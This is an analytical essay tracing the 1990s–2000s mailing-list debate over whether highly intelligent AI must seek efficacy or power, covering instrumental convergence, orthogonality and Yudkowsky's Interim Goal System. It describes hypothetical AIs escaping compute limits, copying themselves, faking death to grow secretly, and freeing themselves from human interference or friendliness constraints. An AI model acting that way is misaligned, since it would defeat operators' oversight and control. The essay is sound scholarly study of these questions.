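# Must a highly intelligent AI seek efficacy or power? The early mailing-list debate and what followed

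## The question, its terms and the mailing lists

Since at least the 1990s, people have disagreed over whether a highly intelligent AI must seek efficacy or power, whatever its makers built it to do. If it must, a machine could be dangerous even when its task is harmless. Much of the early argument took place on two internet mailing lists, and philosophers, mathematicians and experimenters have since taken it up.

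Suppose a machine's only job is to prove theorems, and it learns at the start of its work that its operators have limited it to a hundred hours of computing time. It is intelligent enough to see some ways around the limit, such as asking for more hours, exploiting a fault in the scheduling software, or copying itself to another computer. Must it try? Perhaps it must, because a mind that leaves a removable obstacle in place is not very intelligent. Perhaps it will try only because more hours would mean more theorems, and its intelligence just lets it work that out. Or perhaps nothing pushes it to try, and it proves what it can in a hundred hours and stops.

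Efficacy here means a system's general capacity to bring about the outcomes it aims at, whatever they are. Efficacy-seeking is acting to increase or protect that capacity. Power is narrower, and means control over resources and future options. The prover might double its output by finding a better way to search for proofs, which would raise its efficacy without taking anything from anyone. If it took over the computer down the corridor, it would gain power as well. So even if intelligent systems will seek efficacy, it doesn't follow that they will seek power. The necessity claim is that any highly intelligent system must seek one or the other.

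### Goals, capacities and dispositions

A final goal, which the early posters called a "supergoal", is something a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is something it pursues only because it expects doing so to serve a final goal. In September 2000, Jason Joel Thompson asked on one of the lists whether getting round limits on one's efficacy is an essential part of superior intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that Thompson had confused supergoals with subgoals. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

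In principle, the two kinds of goal can be told apart by making the thing pursued useless and seeing whether the system still pursues it. Suppose the operators arrange matters so that extra hours cannot produce a single extra theorem, and the prover knows this. If it still tries to get hours, then hours were not merely a subgoal. The test is harder to run on a real machine, because a machine that keeps trying may not have noticed that the hours no longer help.

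Small differences in the final goal also matter. If the goal is to "prove as many theorems as possible", a hundred-hour limit is an obstacle. If it is to "prove as many theorems as possible in the hundred hours allowed", the limit is part of the goal, and theorems that the machine proves outside those hours do not count.

Having a capacity is different from being disposed to use it or enlarge it. The prover has the capacity to get past the scheduler if an attempt would succeed, and the disposition if it would make that attempt in the right circumstances. A locksmith can open the neighbours' front door but may never want to. This distinction is easy to miss when people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different settings. A more intelligent system then has more efficacy by definition, but it doesn't follow that the system will act to gain still more.

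### Four readings of the necessity claim

On the definitional reading, the necessity claim is true because of what "intelligence" means, much as bachelors are unmarried by definition. A prover that noticed a removable limit and left it alone would therefore not count as superintelligent, however good its proofs. A coherent description of a counterexample is enough to refute this, without anyone building the machine. One such counterexample is a system that outdoes every human mathematician, understands its computing limit perfectly well, and has no inclination to change it. A defender can reply that such a system is not what they mean by "intelligent". That keeps the claim true, but only as a statement about how the defender uses the word, so it doesn't help an engineer predict whether the next prover will tamper with the scheduler.

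On the instrumental reading, a system seeks efficacy because efficacy serves its goals, whatever those are. The prover seeks more hours because it can prove more theorems with them. Whether trying to get more hours helps depends on the chance of success, the consequences of failure and the goal. Suppose the prover has a hundred hours and finds one theorem an hour. An attempt to get another hundred hours takes up ten of the first hundred and succeeds with probability *p*. A prover that makes the attempt finds 90 + 100*p* theorems on average, which is more than 100 if *p* is above 0.1. If the operators switch the machine off whenever an attempt fails, before it has proved anything, the average becomes 190*p*, and the attempt raises the average only if *p* is above about 0.53. If the machine's goal is instead to settle one particular conjecture, which it is certain to do in five hours, the attempt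 gains it nothing at any value of *p*.

A single goal like that last one refutes the instrumental reading as a claim about every possible system. Most of its defenders make the weaker claim that some subgoals serve a wide range of final goals, so intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom published between 2007 and 2014. To refute it, a critic would have to show that goals not served by extra efficacy are common, either in general or among the machines people actually build, or that systems often fail to pursue what would be useful to them.

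The selection reading concerns a population of machines rather than any one machine. On this reading, competition and copying leave only systems that seek efficacy. For example, in a population of a thousand theorem provers with slightly different habits, those that grab idle machine time would prove more theorems, and their owners would copy them more often. After enough rounds of copying, the provers that don't grab machine time would be gone. This could happen without any prover reasoning about its goals. But the argument requires that the provers' habits vary, that copies inherit those habits, and that grabbing machine time leads to more copies. Operators who deleted every prover they caught grabbing machine time would reverse the selection, provided they caught enough of them.

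On the final-value reading, efficacy is, becomes or ought to be an intelligent system's final goal. A theorem prover with this goal would keep collecting processors after it had proved every theorem on its list. The "is" and "becomes" versions are factual claims. If they are meant to cover all highly intelligent systems, one such system that stopped seeking efficacy once it had no further use for it would refute both. It would not refute the "ought" version, which is a claim about value and has to be answered with an argument about value.

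People on the lists were familiar with something close to the "ought" version, though they applied it to themselves. In *The Extropian Principles*, the philosopher Max More (1996) put "Boundless Expansion" first among the movement's values and explained it as seeking more "intelligence, wisdom, and effectiveness", a longer life and the removal of limits. A text that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as the 1992 version says "personal power" instead of "effectiveness". More wanted to remove limits "to self-actualization", so even in the *Principles* effectiveness may have been a means to an end. By October 2000 the heading had become "Perpetual Progress". More (2000) explained in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* that the old heading had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake".

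All four readings fit the prover that seeks more hours, so a report of a machine doing so is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Cases where efficacy is no longer useful are more informative. Once the list of theorems is finished, a prover that wanted hours only to prove theorems has no reason to want more, while one that values efficacy for itself keeps seeking them. A prover might also keep seeking them without valuing anything, out of a habit that selection favoured because it was useful to the prover's ancestors.

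### The Extropians list and SL4

The idea appeared in fiction before it reached the mailing lists. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program learns to break into computers and spread through them. Later it finds ways to improve its own intelligence, adopts self-preservation and gathering resources as subgoals, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The novel raises the question of whether intelligent machines in general would behave this way, but a story about one imagined program cannot settle it.

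The Extropians list grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, considered the mailing list perhaps the most important thing the institute ran. Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the list and soon handed it over, according to More's post *Re: History/archive of list* (1996). The exact start date is a little uncertain. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later received the first Bitcoin transaction, recalled in the post *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) joining in August 1991, and took that to be at or near the beginning.

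Bostrom names Finney, Alexander Chislenko, the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. In September 1998 members of the list debated the "singularity", the idea that smarter-than-human minds will bring changes too fast and too strange for people to foresee. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose version of the idea was under discussion, joined in. The fifteen selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two by Vinge and two by Yudkowsky.

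SL4 was a smaller offshoot. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of how extreme a future technology people can face with "calm acceptance", in the words of the Foresight Institute's page on the scale. Superintelligent AI was a main topic. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox (2001) told the older list that SL4 subscribers were discussing an open-source "seed AI", a program that would improve itself, and how the public might react to it. This was by the spring of 2001.

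SL4 also had a moderator. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to repeating the basics. The two lists shared many readers. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber names Finney, Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as big names of the period, but is unsure which of them were on SL4.

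### What survives, and what a post can show

The first five years of the Extropians list are missing from the public record. The list was private, and anyone who wanted to pass on a post needed its writer's permission. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that anything of value from those years was "essentially lost", since a public archive would have meant asking "a ton of people" for permission. One purpose of the rule was to let subscribers speak without their employers finding out, which More agreed had been a consideration. A later post, *Re: PR disasters* (2000), similarly argues that people would censor themselves if they feared their words would be used against them later.

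In the summer of 1996 the list moved to a new server and opened up. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, announced a public archive that was a couple of weeks old and said that none existed for earlier years, though private copies later turned out to exist. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, had thought that the list began in 1996. When he learned of the missing years, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied in the same thread, telling him to relax because More had "practically all of it" privately and believed that a couple of others did too. Those copies have not become a public archive.

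The record is good from 1996 onwards. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and 256,000 messages with the successor list included. There may be a gap between the two lists. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* dates the old archive to 1996 to 2003 and the start of the new one to October 2003, but a veteran of both lists puts the gap at about a year and a half. For SL4, a surviving mirror holds posts from at least the spring of 2000 (Greg A, 2000, *Re: washington post article*) to February 2009 (Aleksei Riikonen, 2009, on Google and NASA backing a "Singularity University").

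The list posts were more like remarks in a seminar than papers. No referee reviewed them, and writers often answered a few quoted lines within hours of reading them. Yudkowsky's reply to Thompson is two paragraphs long. Bostrom calls the quality of the postings "varied (putting it mildly)", but also thinks the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

Posts are good evidence of who made an argument, in what words and when, but poor evidence that the argument was new, because an earlier version may be in the five years of posts that nobody can read. A single post also doesn't show what the list as a whole believed, and subscribers disliked it when outsiders wrote as though it did. *Re: PR disasters*, whose archived copy has no author's name, mentions the taunt "extropians believe X" and suggests a mailing list that would replace every sender's name with a pseudonym.

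## 1996 to 1999: survival, goals and a mind that starts with none

In November 1996, a few months after the Extropians list opened its public archive, some subscribers were arguing about what intelligent beings ultimately want. Dejan Vucinic (1996), in *Re: U-Prime (and the Universe as 'God')*, treated all human goals, including scientific inquiry, as subgoals of the urges to survive and reproduce. E. Shaun Russell objected that people also want to explore. Stephen de Vries (1996), in *Re: Survival ethic (U-Prime)*, replied that people explore only to survive, and that all of de Vries's own subgoals contributed to "the biggie which is: survive or die".

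De Vries's evidence was that ancestors with no wish to explore would probably have left no living descendants. That may well explain why people are curious, but it doesn't mean that curious people explore in order to survive. Cavers explore unmapped, flooded caves knowing that it makes them less likely to survive. If a final goal is one that people keep pursuing even when it is useless for anything else, then exploring is a final goal for some people, even if it helped their ancestors survive.

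Yudkowsky objected on different grounds. He thought the drive to survive was left in animals by evolution, and expected "Powers", as he called superintelligences, to erase it once they saw how absurd it was. He thought nobody could compete with them or threaten them. They would deduce the meaning of life and base their motivations on it. The answer would be obvious to all of them, so they would never need to argue. If human life had any true meaning, they would know it at once, and would upload and upgrade everyone.

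This overlooks survival as a subgoal. If the meaning of life turned out to be composing music, a Power would have to exist to compose it. Yudkowsky's question about who would threaten the Powers partly answers this, because a Power that nothing endangers doesn't need to act to stay alive. But it is a guess that nothing would endanger them, and it wouldn't hold for a machine whose operators can switch it off.

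In February 1999, a subscriber who signed as den Otter supplied the missing point, that survival is the prerequisite for all other actions. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in September, den Otter applied this to superintelligences, arguing that unless suicide is the meaning of life, they will have to keep self-preservation, since "You need to be alive to do things." This is the instrumental reading, applied to survival instead of efficacy. Den Otter also concluded that survival should be everyone's "prime directive", which doesn't follow. Fuel is a prerequisite for every car journey, but people don't drive for the sake of fuel, and they will burn the last of it to reach a hospital. Den Otter's other reason was that no goal is of any use to you once you are dead. That is true only if you care about nothing except what you will be alive to enjoy, and a parent who dies saving a child evidently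 cares about something else.

### Why Yudkowsky expected ethical machines

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in December 1996. He wrote that a goal has a value and a justification, and that a mind benefits from questioning the justification. For example, someone crossing the room for a tissue can stop on finding one at hand. Most goals rest on other goals, and the chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there without any justification. Yudkowsky defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself. He thought such a goal would be the same for every observer, and that any mind which questioned all its goals would at least form the idea of it. He hadn't found it himself, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning", which was to find the real one by way of the Singularity. He thought the same chain of logic would hold for a Power. Two weeks earlier, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996)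 had put the Interim Meaning more briefly, as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible.

A self-justifying goal, if one exists, need not favour people, and Yudkowsky came to see that. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms. He had once thought they would do this only if human survival threatened them, but now he accepted that "simple efficiency may require it". On the same day he announced a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The contents listed in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 1998) included a chapter on "Interim Goal Systems" and another headed "No Asimov Laws".

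### Does intelligence need goals?

The fullest argument over that design began in February 1999, in a thread on additions to an FAQ. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wanted AIs to have respect for human rights as one of their fundamental values, meaning their final goals. He wrote that understanding human morality wouldn't be enough, because they also had to want to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with. He went further on 25 February, writing in a branch of the thread titled "Posthuman mind control" that "SIs probably don't have goal systems, period."

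He meant that an AI's choices come out of its reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't need a separate list of things to want. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a goal as a cache, a stored result that saves working something out again. Someone who wants to stay healthy could weigh the benefits of exercise every morning, but having the goal of running every morning is quicker. A mind with enough computing power and a better design might do without such shortcuts. He had realised this only that day, and wrote that he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI to keep its goal system well into superintelligence.

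Bostrom answered on 27 February that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. Explaining an action as purposeful means saying what the agent is trying to achieve and how it plans to do so. On this view, intelligent behaviour requires goals by definition. He distinguished goals from emotions, which he thought an intelligent agent could lack. A cold but shrewd military commander may feel nothing, but has to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

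Yudkowsky and Bostrom were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky denied that a superintelligence would have a particular component, a goal system, while Bostrom asserted that it would have outcomes it was trying to bring about. A chess program could have its preference for winning spread over a million numbers, none of which is labelled "win", and still play to win. Yudkowsky's later definition of a goal is close to Bostrom's. In September 2000 he described a goal as a mental image of a state of the world that the mind makes its deliberate decisions to bring about, as far as it can foresee their results. A mind with no goal system could have goals in that sense.

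If Bostrom is right, the definitional reading is true of having goals, but it doesn't follow that it is true of seeking efficacy or power. A robot he imagined a few days later, for another purpose, shows why. RatioBot operates on a computer screen and has a list that assigns a numerical value to each possible state of the screen. It simulates every possible sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the highest value. RatioBotII adds a module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals for the ten-move planner. Unlike the values on the list, these subgoals are not fundamental.

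The screen could also contain locked rooms and a key that opens all of them. If the best state on the list has the robot in a corner of its current room, both robots go there and stay, without touching the key. If the best state has the robot in a locked room thirty moves away, RatioBotII has a reason to fetch the key first. Both versions have goals and plan equally well. Whether the robot seeks more efficacy depends on the numbers on the list and the layout of the rooms.

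Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about whether a mind could reason its way to new fundamental values. Yudkowsky thought people do this whenever they change religion, and said that his own had moved from survival to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and then to "do what is right". Bostrom had already asked by what criteria a superintelligence would decide that its fundamental values needed changing. If it was to improve its goals, he asked, "Improve according to what standard?" He added that values can change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty, and that the values people profess are often not the ones that drive them. He found "do what is right" nearly empty. Yudkowsky replied that it made some difference, because he would give up on the Singularity if he came to think the Singularity was wrong.

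If Yudkowsky was right, the goals a builder gave an AI would matter much less, because the AI would reason its way to others. He thought he could demonstrate this with a machine that starts with no goals.

### The Interim Goal System

The demonstration, in Yudkowsky's post of 24 February, begins with a reasoner that has no goals, like a RatioBot whose list is empty. The reasoner can still form propositions, so it considers two, of which exactly one must be true. Either some goal has nonzero value, or all goals have zero value. It gives the first an unknown probability, here called *q*, and the second 1 − *q*.

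Next it compares its options under each. If all goals have zero value, then every option is as good as every other, and this half of the calculation can't favour any of them. Suppose that, if some goal does have value, option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 4. The expected values are:

| Option | Some goal has value (probability *q*) | No goal has value (probability 1 − *q*) | Expected value | At *q* = 0.5 | At *q* = 0.01 |
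| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*q* | 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4*q* | 2 | 0.04 |

A is worth more at every *q* above zero, and always by the same ratio. The reasoner can therefore divide both figures by *q* and choose as if some goal certainly had value. Yudkowsky specified that it does this without assuming that any goal does. At *q* = 0 the method fails, because both options are then worth nothing. Yudkowsky (1998) had already written in *Singularity Analysis* that a superintelligence would stop acting if it became certain that all goals have zero value. He gave that a "moderate probability" and didn't worry about it, since that possibility also has no effect on any decision about what to do now.

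The reasoner now has a placeholder, a goal *G* of unknown content and unknown but non-zero value. It needs some knowledge to get from *G* to an action. Yudkowsky expected any general AI to have, or to work out, rules that apply to any goal. His example was that thinking about a goal is a useful subgoal of that goal. Applying this rule to *G* gives the reasoner its first interim goal, to think about *G*. He called this a trivial case, but it was enough for his claim that a mind given no goals could acquire one.

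The post and others from the time mention several more. According to *Comparative AI disasters*, in the usual version of the design the reasoner tied *G* to the difference in usefulness between superintelligence and its present intelligence, so it would want to become or build something smarter. It would be cautious about altering itself, because a mistake might shut it down, and even more cautious about altering its goals, because a mistake there could be an "unbounded catastrophe". It would probably also acquire some version of what its programmers wanted. If they had written in the goal "make humans happy", their doing so would be evidence about *G*, and the reasoner would form its own interim value for human happiness. That value would probably be positive and would almost certainly differ a little from the programmers' value. Yudkowsky worried that an AI with both versions of the goal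 might go insane over the conflict, which was one of his reasons for leaving initial goals out.

Thinking harder and becoming more intelligent both increase efficacy, and the case for them is supposed to hold whatever *G* is. The Interim Goal System therefore takes the instrumental reading further than later defenders of that reading would. If Yudkowsky's argument worked, even an agent with no final goal would have reason to seek efficacy. He reasoned the same way about his own life, writing in August 1999 that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and that creating a superintelligence and protecting it from interference was a subgoal of doing so.

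### Which action does the unknown goal favour?

The figures 10 and 4 in the table were made up, and they can't be derived from the cancellation. It removes *q*, the chance that anything matters at all, but doesn't determine what matters if something does. Bostrom made this objection the next day. He wrote that if we know absolutely nothing about the true values, then for all we know it would be horribly bad for anybody to go looking for them.

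Suppose a reasoner is choosing between searching for *G* and doing nothing, which is worth 0. If some goal has value, searching is worth +10 with probability *r* and −10 with probability 1 − *r*. The expected value of searching is then 10*q*(2*r* − 1), where *q* is the probability that some goal has value. Its sign depends only on *r*. At *r* = 0.5, a natural figure for a reasoner that knows nothing, searching is worth no more than doing nothing. Even a search that is likely to help can be worse than doing nothing. If it is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −1,000 with probability 0.02, the average is 9.8 − 20, or −10.2, before multiplying by *q*.

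Yudkowsky did not think the cancellation was enough by itself. In the original post, he granted that the reasoner needs knowledge before it can make specific choices, and claimed that the knowledge it needs to solve ordinary problems would "almost always" be enough to link *G* to something. The argument therefore rests on rules such as the one about thinking, which is a good rule for winning at chess or curing a disease but a bad one for falling asleep. To apply it to *G*, the reasoner must assume that *G* resembles the goals for which the rule works, which is already a belief about what is valuable.

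Whoever supplies the rules also strongly influences which interim goals emerge. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he told Bostrom that he would be happier if people shaped an AI's rules and knowledge to get the interim goals they wanted. He did so himself in *Comparative AI disasters*. To make a fair comparison with an AI built to maximise joy, he changed the link so that *G* depended on pleasure being good and pain bad, instead of on the usefulness of superintelligence. He kept the blank slate and the cancellation the same but got a different goal. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the reasoning produces goals "totally independent" of what a builder puts in, unless only the builder's goals, and not the rules, count as input.

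Bostrom had two other objections. The first was that people are not as ignorant as the argument requires. In December 1998, replying to an earlier version, he pointed out that probably everybody on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If it is also good that people now alive survive, and delaying the Singularity by a year would greatly improve their chances, then it would be right to wait, and the "Interim Meaning" of getting there as fast as possible would be wrong. The second objection was that an agent is rational if it maximises expected utility, with utility determined by its present preferences. Somebody who has considered the long-term consequences and would still rather play the video game *Duke Nukem* than look for objective values isn't irrational to go on playing. By this standard, the blank slate has no utility to maximise because it prefers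 nothing, so the calculation can't start.

Yudkowsky could reply that this assumes its conclusion, because the reasoner is considering whether there could be values that don't depend on anyone's preferences. But he would then need to explain why a mind with no preferences would act on such values even if it found them. It would do so if it were built to choose whichever option has the higher expected value, but that would also give it something very like a final goal, so it would not quite start without one.

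### Value to one agent and not another

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that the original pair of propositions left out the possibility that a goal might have value to one agent and to nobody else. Fabulich's own goals were real, but they gave Yudkowsky no reason to act. If all value is like this, an AI might break Fabulich down for spare parts and be correct to count that as good, while Fabulich would be correct to count it as bad. Fabulich would then be right not to help build the AI.

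The possibility that value differs from agent to agent still affects the decision, unlike the possibility that there is no value at all. Suppose a person deciding whether to help gives a probability of 0.3 to value being the same for everyone, 0.5 to value differing from agent to agent, and 0.2 to there being no value. Helping is worth 10 in the first case, −8 to them in the second because of what the AI may do, and 0 in the third. The expected value of helping is therefore 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = −1, which is less than the 0 they get from staying at home.

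The objection is stronger against people building such an AI than against the AI's own reasoning. A blank slate has no values, so if all value is relative to an agent, every option is worth zero to it. That possibility doesn't affect its choice, just as the possibility that nothing has value didn't. But Fabulich was writing about whether to support the project, and that decision depends on people's values.

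Yudkowsky replied within hours that the section on Interim Goal Systems was out of date. He said the system made no assumption about whether goals are relative to an observer. The AI assumed only that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. Yudkowsky said he had "decoupled" the design from objective morality. This deals with the gap in the logic but makes Fabulich's practical worry worse. People had some reason to want an AI to find and act on an unknown goal that was supposed to be the same for everyone, but they have much less reason to want an AI to do what is most correct to the AI.

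### The revision and the later verdict

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed the design. In the thread "Goals was: Transparency and IP", Samantha Atkins read the Interim Goal System as saying that an AI obviously needs initial goals of non-zero value, which somebody would have to choose later. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant nearly the opposite, that an AI didn't need initial goals to get running. But he now believed, unlike two years earlier, that programmers could give it default goals to follow in case there was no "meaning of life". He had changed his own goals in the same way. When he thought interim goals were sufficient, he would have professed no others, but now he had one set of goals in case morality was objective and another in case it was subjective.

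This undoes the cancellation. Suppose that, when there is no meaning of life, the default goals make option B worth 5 and option A worth nothing, and the other figures in the table stay the same. A is still worth 10*q*, but B is now worth 4*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − *q*, so A is better only if *q* is above about 0.45. The AI can no longer ignore the chance that nothing has objective value, and the default goals its programmers gave it affect what it does.

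The same post contains an instrumental argument about power. Atkins had written that any intelligent system, even one without a human evolutionary past, might rebel if it saw that other minds were controlling it and blocking its goals. "Precisely," Yudkowsky replied. He applied the point to the "Sysop", the superintelligence he hoped would settle conflicts between other minds. If its goal was to be friendly to humans and humans interfered, it would remove the interference but not the humans, because removing them would be a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal". So "of course" the Sysop would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference. In 1996 he had expected Powers to be above wanting even to survive. Now he expected a friendly one to free itself from human control as a means to being friendly. He used the same distinction between subgoals and supergoals that month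 in his reply to Thompson about efficacy.

In December 2004, Yudkowsky replied on SL4 to a subscriber who wanted a way to tell investors what AI was likely to do. His answer was "Turn the solar system into paperclips." In the same post, he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", and would have been even if people on the Extropians list hadn't kept asking him about it. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and in defending himself against it he had come to believe something false about AIs. This explains why he held the view but doesn't refute it. Bostrom had already argued against it in his replies on the Extropians list, and he later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the opposing view, that more or less any level of intelligence can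 go with more or less any final goal.

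## September 2000: is seeking efficacy part of intelligence?

On 5 September 2000, a subscriber to the Extropians list who signed as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people. The message has not turned up, but several replies quote it. Zero Powers imagined being a mind far more intelligent than its makers. The makers seem to have been ants, because Brent Allsop's reply changed the ants to dogs. Zero Powers didn't expect such a mind to be malignant like the Blight, the hostile intelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but thought it would feel exploited if its makers kept bringing it their "puny, little problems", and would rather go exploring.

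Yudkowsky answered that this was how Zero Powers would feel. He argued that people evolved instincts for spotting cheats and avoiding exploitation because these helped their ancestors, and that a designed mind need not have them. When Michael Lorrey assumed that a superintelligence would be curious, as apes and dolphins are, Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had cited "a bunch of evolved organisms". He thought that supergoals are probably all arbitrary in the end, in which case a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

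It also doesn't follow that a mind with nothing better to do would help when asked, because it has no more reason to help than to ignore the request. It will help only if someone has built it to act on requests, and then it already has a goal.

### Can a mind choose its own goals?

Finney began by arguing that an AI would be "a smart coding aid" long before it was as smart as an ordinary human, let alone a superintelligence. At that stage it could no more choose its own goals than could Eurisko or Cyc, two AI programs that Douglas Lenat had started. Its creators would have to decide what it worked on, and Finney couldn't see what would replace their guidance if they later switched it off. "Choosing your own goals is like proving your own axioms," he wrote, because choosing means ranking the options, and a ranking already implies a goal.

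Fifteen minutes later, Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" If an AI can't choose its goals, it can't choose to give up friendliness.

Finney's argument rules out choosing goals from nothing, which Yudkowsky had once meant the Interim Goal System to do, but not changing one goal for the sake of another. Allsop looked forward to people being able to make paperwork intensely pleasurable. A poster whose name is missing from the archived copy answered that only desires people already have could motivate such a change, so the change would just give one built-in goal more priority. The poster borrowed Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of agents with different desires, and said that a briefly dominant agent could "lock in" its position. A mind built like that could lose one of its final goals because another was stronger.

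Emlyn O'Regan thought that at least one drive was unavoidable. In O'Regan's view, people have some "fundamental drive for enlightenment", and a superintelligence would need one too, or it would never have developed from its first simple program. Plausibly, something must make a program keep improving itself, but the program need not value improvement for its own sake. A program trying to cure malaria would also have a reason to improve itself if it recognized that it wasn't yet intelligent enough to succeed.

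### Thompson's argument

Thompson joined in the same afternoon. He liked the idea of superintelligences that were happy when they made humans happy, but doubted the arrangement would last. People try to free themselves from their baser instincts, he argued, and a good AI should be able to as well. His example was sleep, which felt good but which he would "route around" if he could do so without nasty side effects. He wrote that a truly successful AI would perhaps need "the keys to the car".

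The next day Thompson asked whether an essential part of superior intelligence isn't the ability to "detect and route around factors that limit its efficacy". This message has not turned up either, so the question is known only from Yudkowsky's quotation. In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed with Thompson about means but not ends. Past a certain level of intelligence, he wrote, designers can tell an AI "what to do, but not how to do it". They can fix its end goals, and within those it is "a free entity" that does whatever it thinks will achieve them.

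He didn't explain why designers can't also fix the means, but O'Regan's post from the day before suggests a reason. O'Regan asked why people would need a superintelligence if they could predict what it would do. For example, someone who could dictate every step of a cure would already know the cure and wouldn't need an AI to find it.

An AI that is free to choose its means is dangerous when its goal is badly stated. Another subscriber remembered a science fiction book in which robots commanded to "Make humans happy" noticed how much humans complained about life and decided to kill them all. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of common sense. But robots with plenty of common sense could know that their makers meant something else and still carry out the command as worded. That knowledge would change their behavior only if their final goal were to do what their makers meant.

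Thompson gave the fullest version of his argument on 19 September, in a neighbouring thread. Yudkowsky had described an AI whose purpose was to stay friendly however its design changed, and asked what force would make it stop. Thompson answered with self-interest, increasing fitness and "self examination of arbitrarily limiting initial parameters". Friendliness limits what an AI can do, he argued, and intelligent entities often examine and thwart limits on their behaviour. Together with the question about efficacy, this gives the following argument:

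1. A highly intelligent system can detect whatever limits its efficacy and find a way round it.
2. It will use this ability on any such limit that it finds.
3. Friendliness limits an AI's behaviour, because it rules out unfriendly actions.
4. Whatever limits an AI's behaviour limits its efficacy.
5. So friendliness limits an AI's efficacy.
6. So a highly intelligent AI will find a way round its own friendliness.

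Premise 2 is stronger than anything Thompson wrote, since he said only "often", but the necessity claim depends on it. The premise is doubtful as it stands, because some limits are not worth removing. A defender could repair it by adding "whenever that is worthwhile".

Premise 4 fails because a system's efficacy depends on what it aims at, and it may aim at friendliness. Suppose an AI has two plans for curing a disease. The first is slow and safe, and the second is faster because it tests drugs on people against their will. If the AI's final goal is to help people without harming anyone, it might score the first plan at 8 and the second at −5. Friendliness rules out the second plan, but the AI loses nothing, since the best plan available is worth 8 either way. The AI may be extremely good at removing obstacles, but that ability doesn't make its final goal an obstacle, because something is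 an obstacle only in relation to a goal.

People were still making the same mistake in 2005. In the SL4 thread *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a subscriber described an AI that wants only to make paperclips and fully understands its own design, and asked where in its software it "up and decides to override that goal". The person who answered still disagreed, but granted that an AI doesn't gain a new motivational module by understanding the ones it has.

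Thompson had partly seen the difficulty. He didn't want to lose his appreciation of sunsets, even though he might get more done without it. But he thought some on the list would say that a really intelligent Thompson would overwrite this desire and use the time better, so a similar desire would protect an AI's friendliness for only "a clock cycle or two". Yet watching sunsets is a poor use of his time only if he values getting things done more. His imagined critics assume that productivity is his final goal, but intelligence alone wouldn't give him that goal.

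### Where Thompson was right

Premise 4 is sometimes true. Suppose the medical AI's final goal is to find cures fast, and its designers have added a separate rule against harming people. It now scores the safe plan at 8 and the harmful one at 20, so following the rule means accepting a score 12 points lower. This AI has a reason to look for a way around the rule that keeps it friendly, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to find one.

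Thompson's remedy would create an AI of this kind. He wanted friendliness to be more useful to the AI than unfriendliness, for example because people kept a hand "close to the plug". An AI that is friendly only to avoid being unplugged has friendliness as a subgoal, which will last as long as the threat does. Thompson also warned that intelligent entities might be able to "hack this".

His sleep example fits a mind with more than one final goal. Someone who enjoys sleep for its own sake may also have other things to do at night. If those matter more, the person has a reason to get rid of the pleasure of sleeping, because it gets in the way. An AI with friendliness as one of several final goals could likewise have a reason to get rid of its friendliness.

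The argument also applies to limits on an AI's means, even if the AI is completely friendly. If it could help more people with internet access, then operators who cut off that access limit its efficacy in the sense Thompson meant. It has a reason to get access unless the attempt would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky accepted this that month when he wrote that his imagined Sysop would make itself independent of human interference. So the answer to Thompson's question is partly yes. A highly intelligent AI will often have reason to get around limits on how it pursues its goal, but not to get around the goal itself.

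### From curiosity to friendliness, or to hostility

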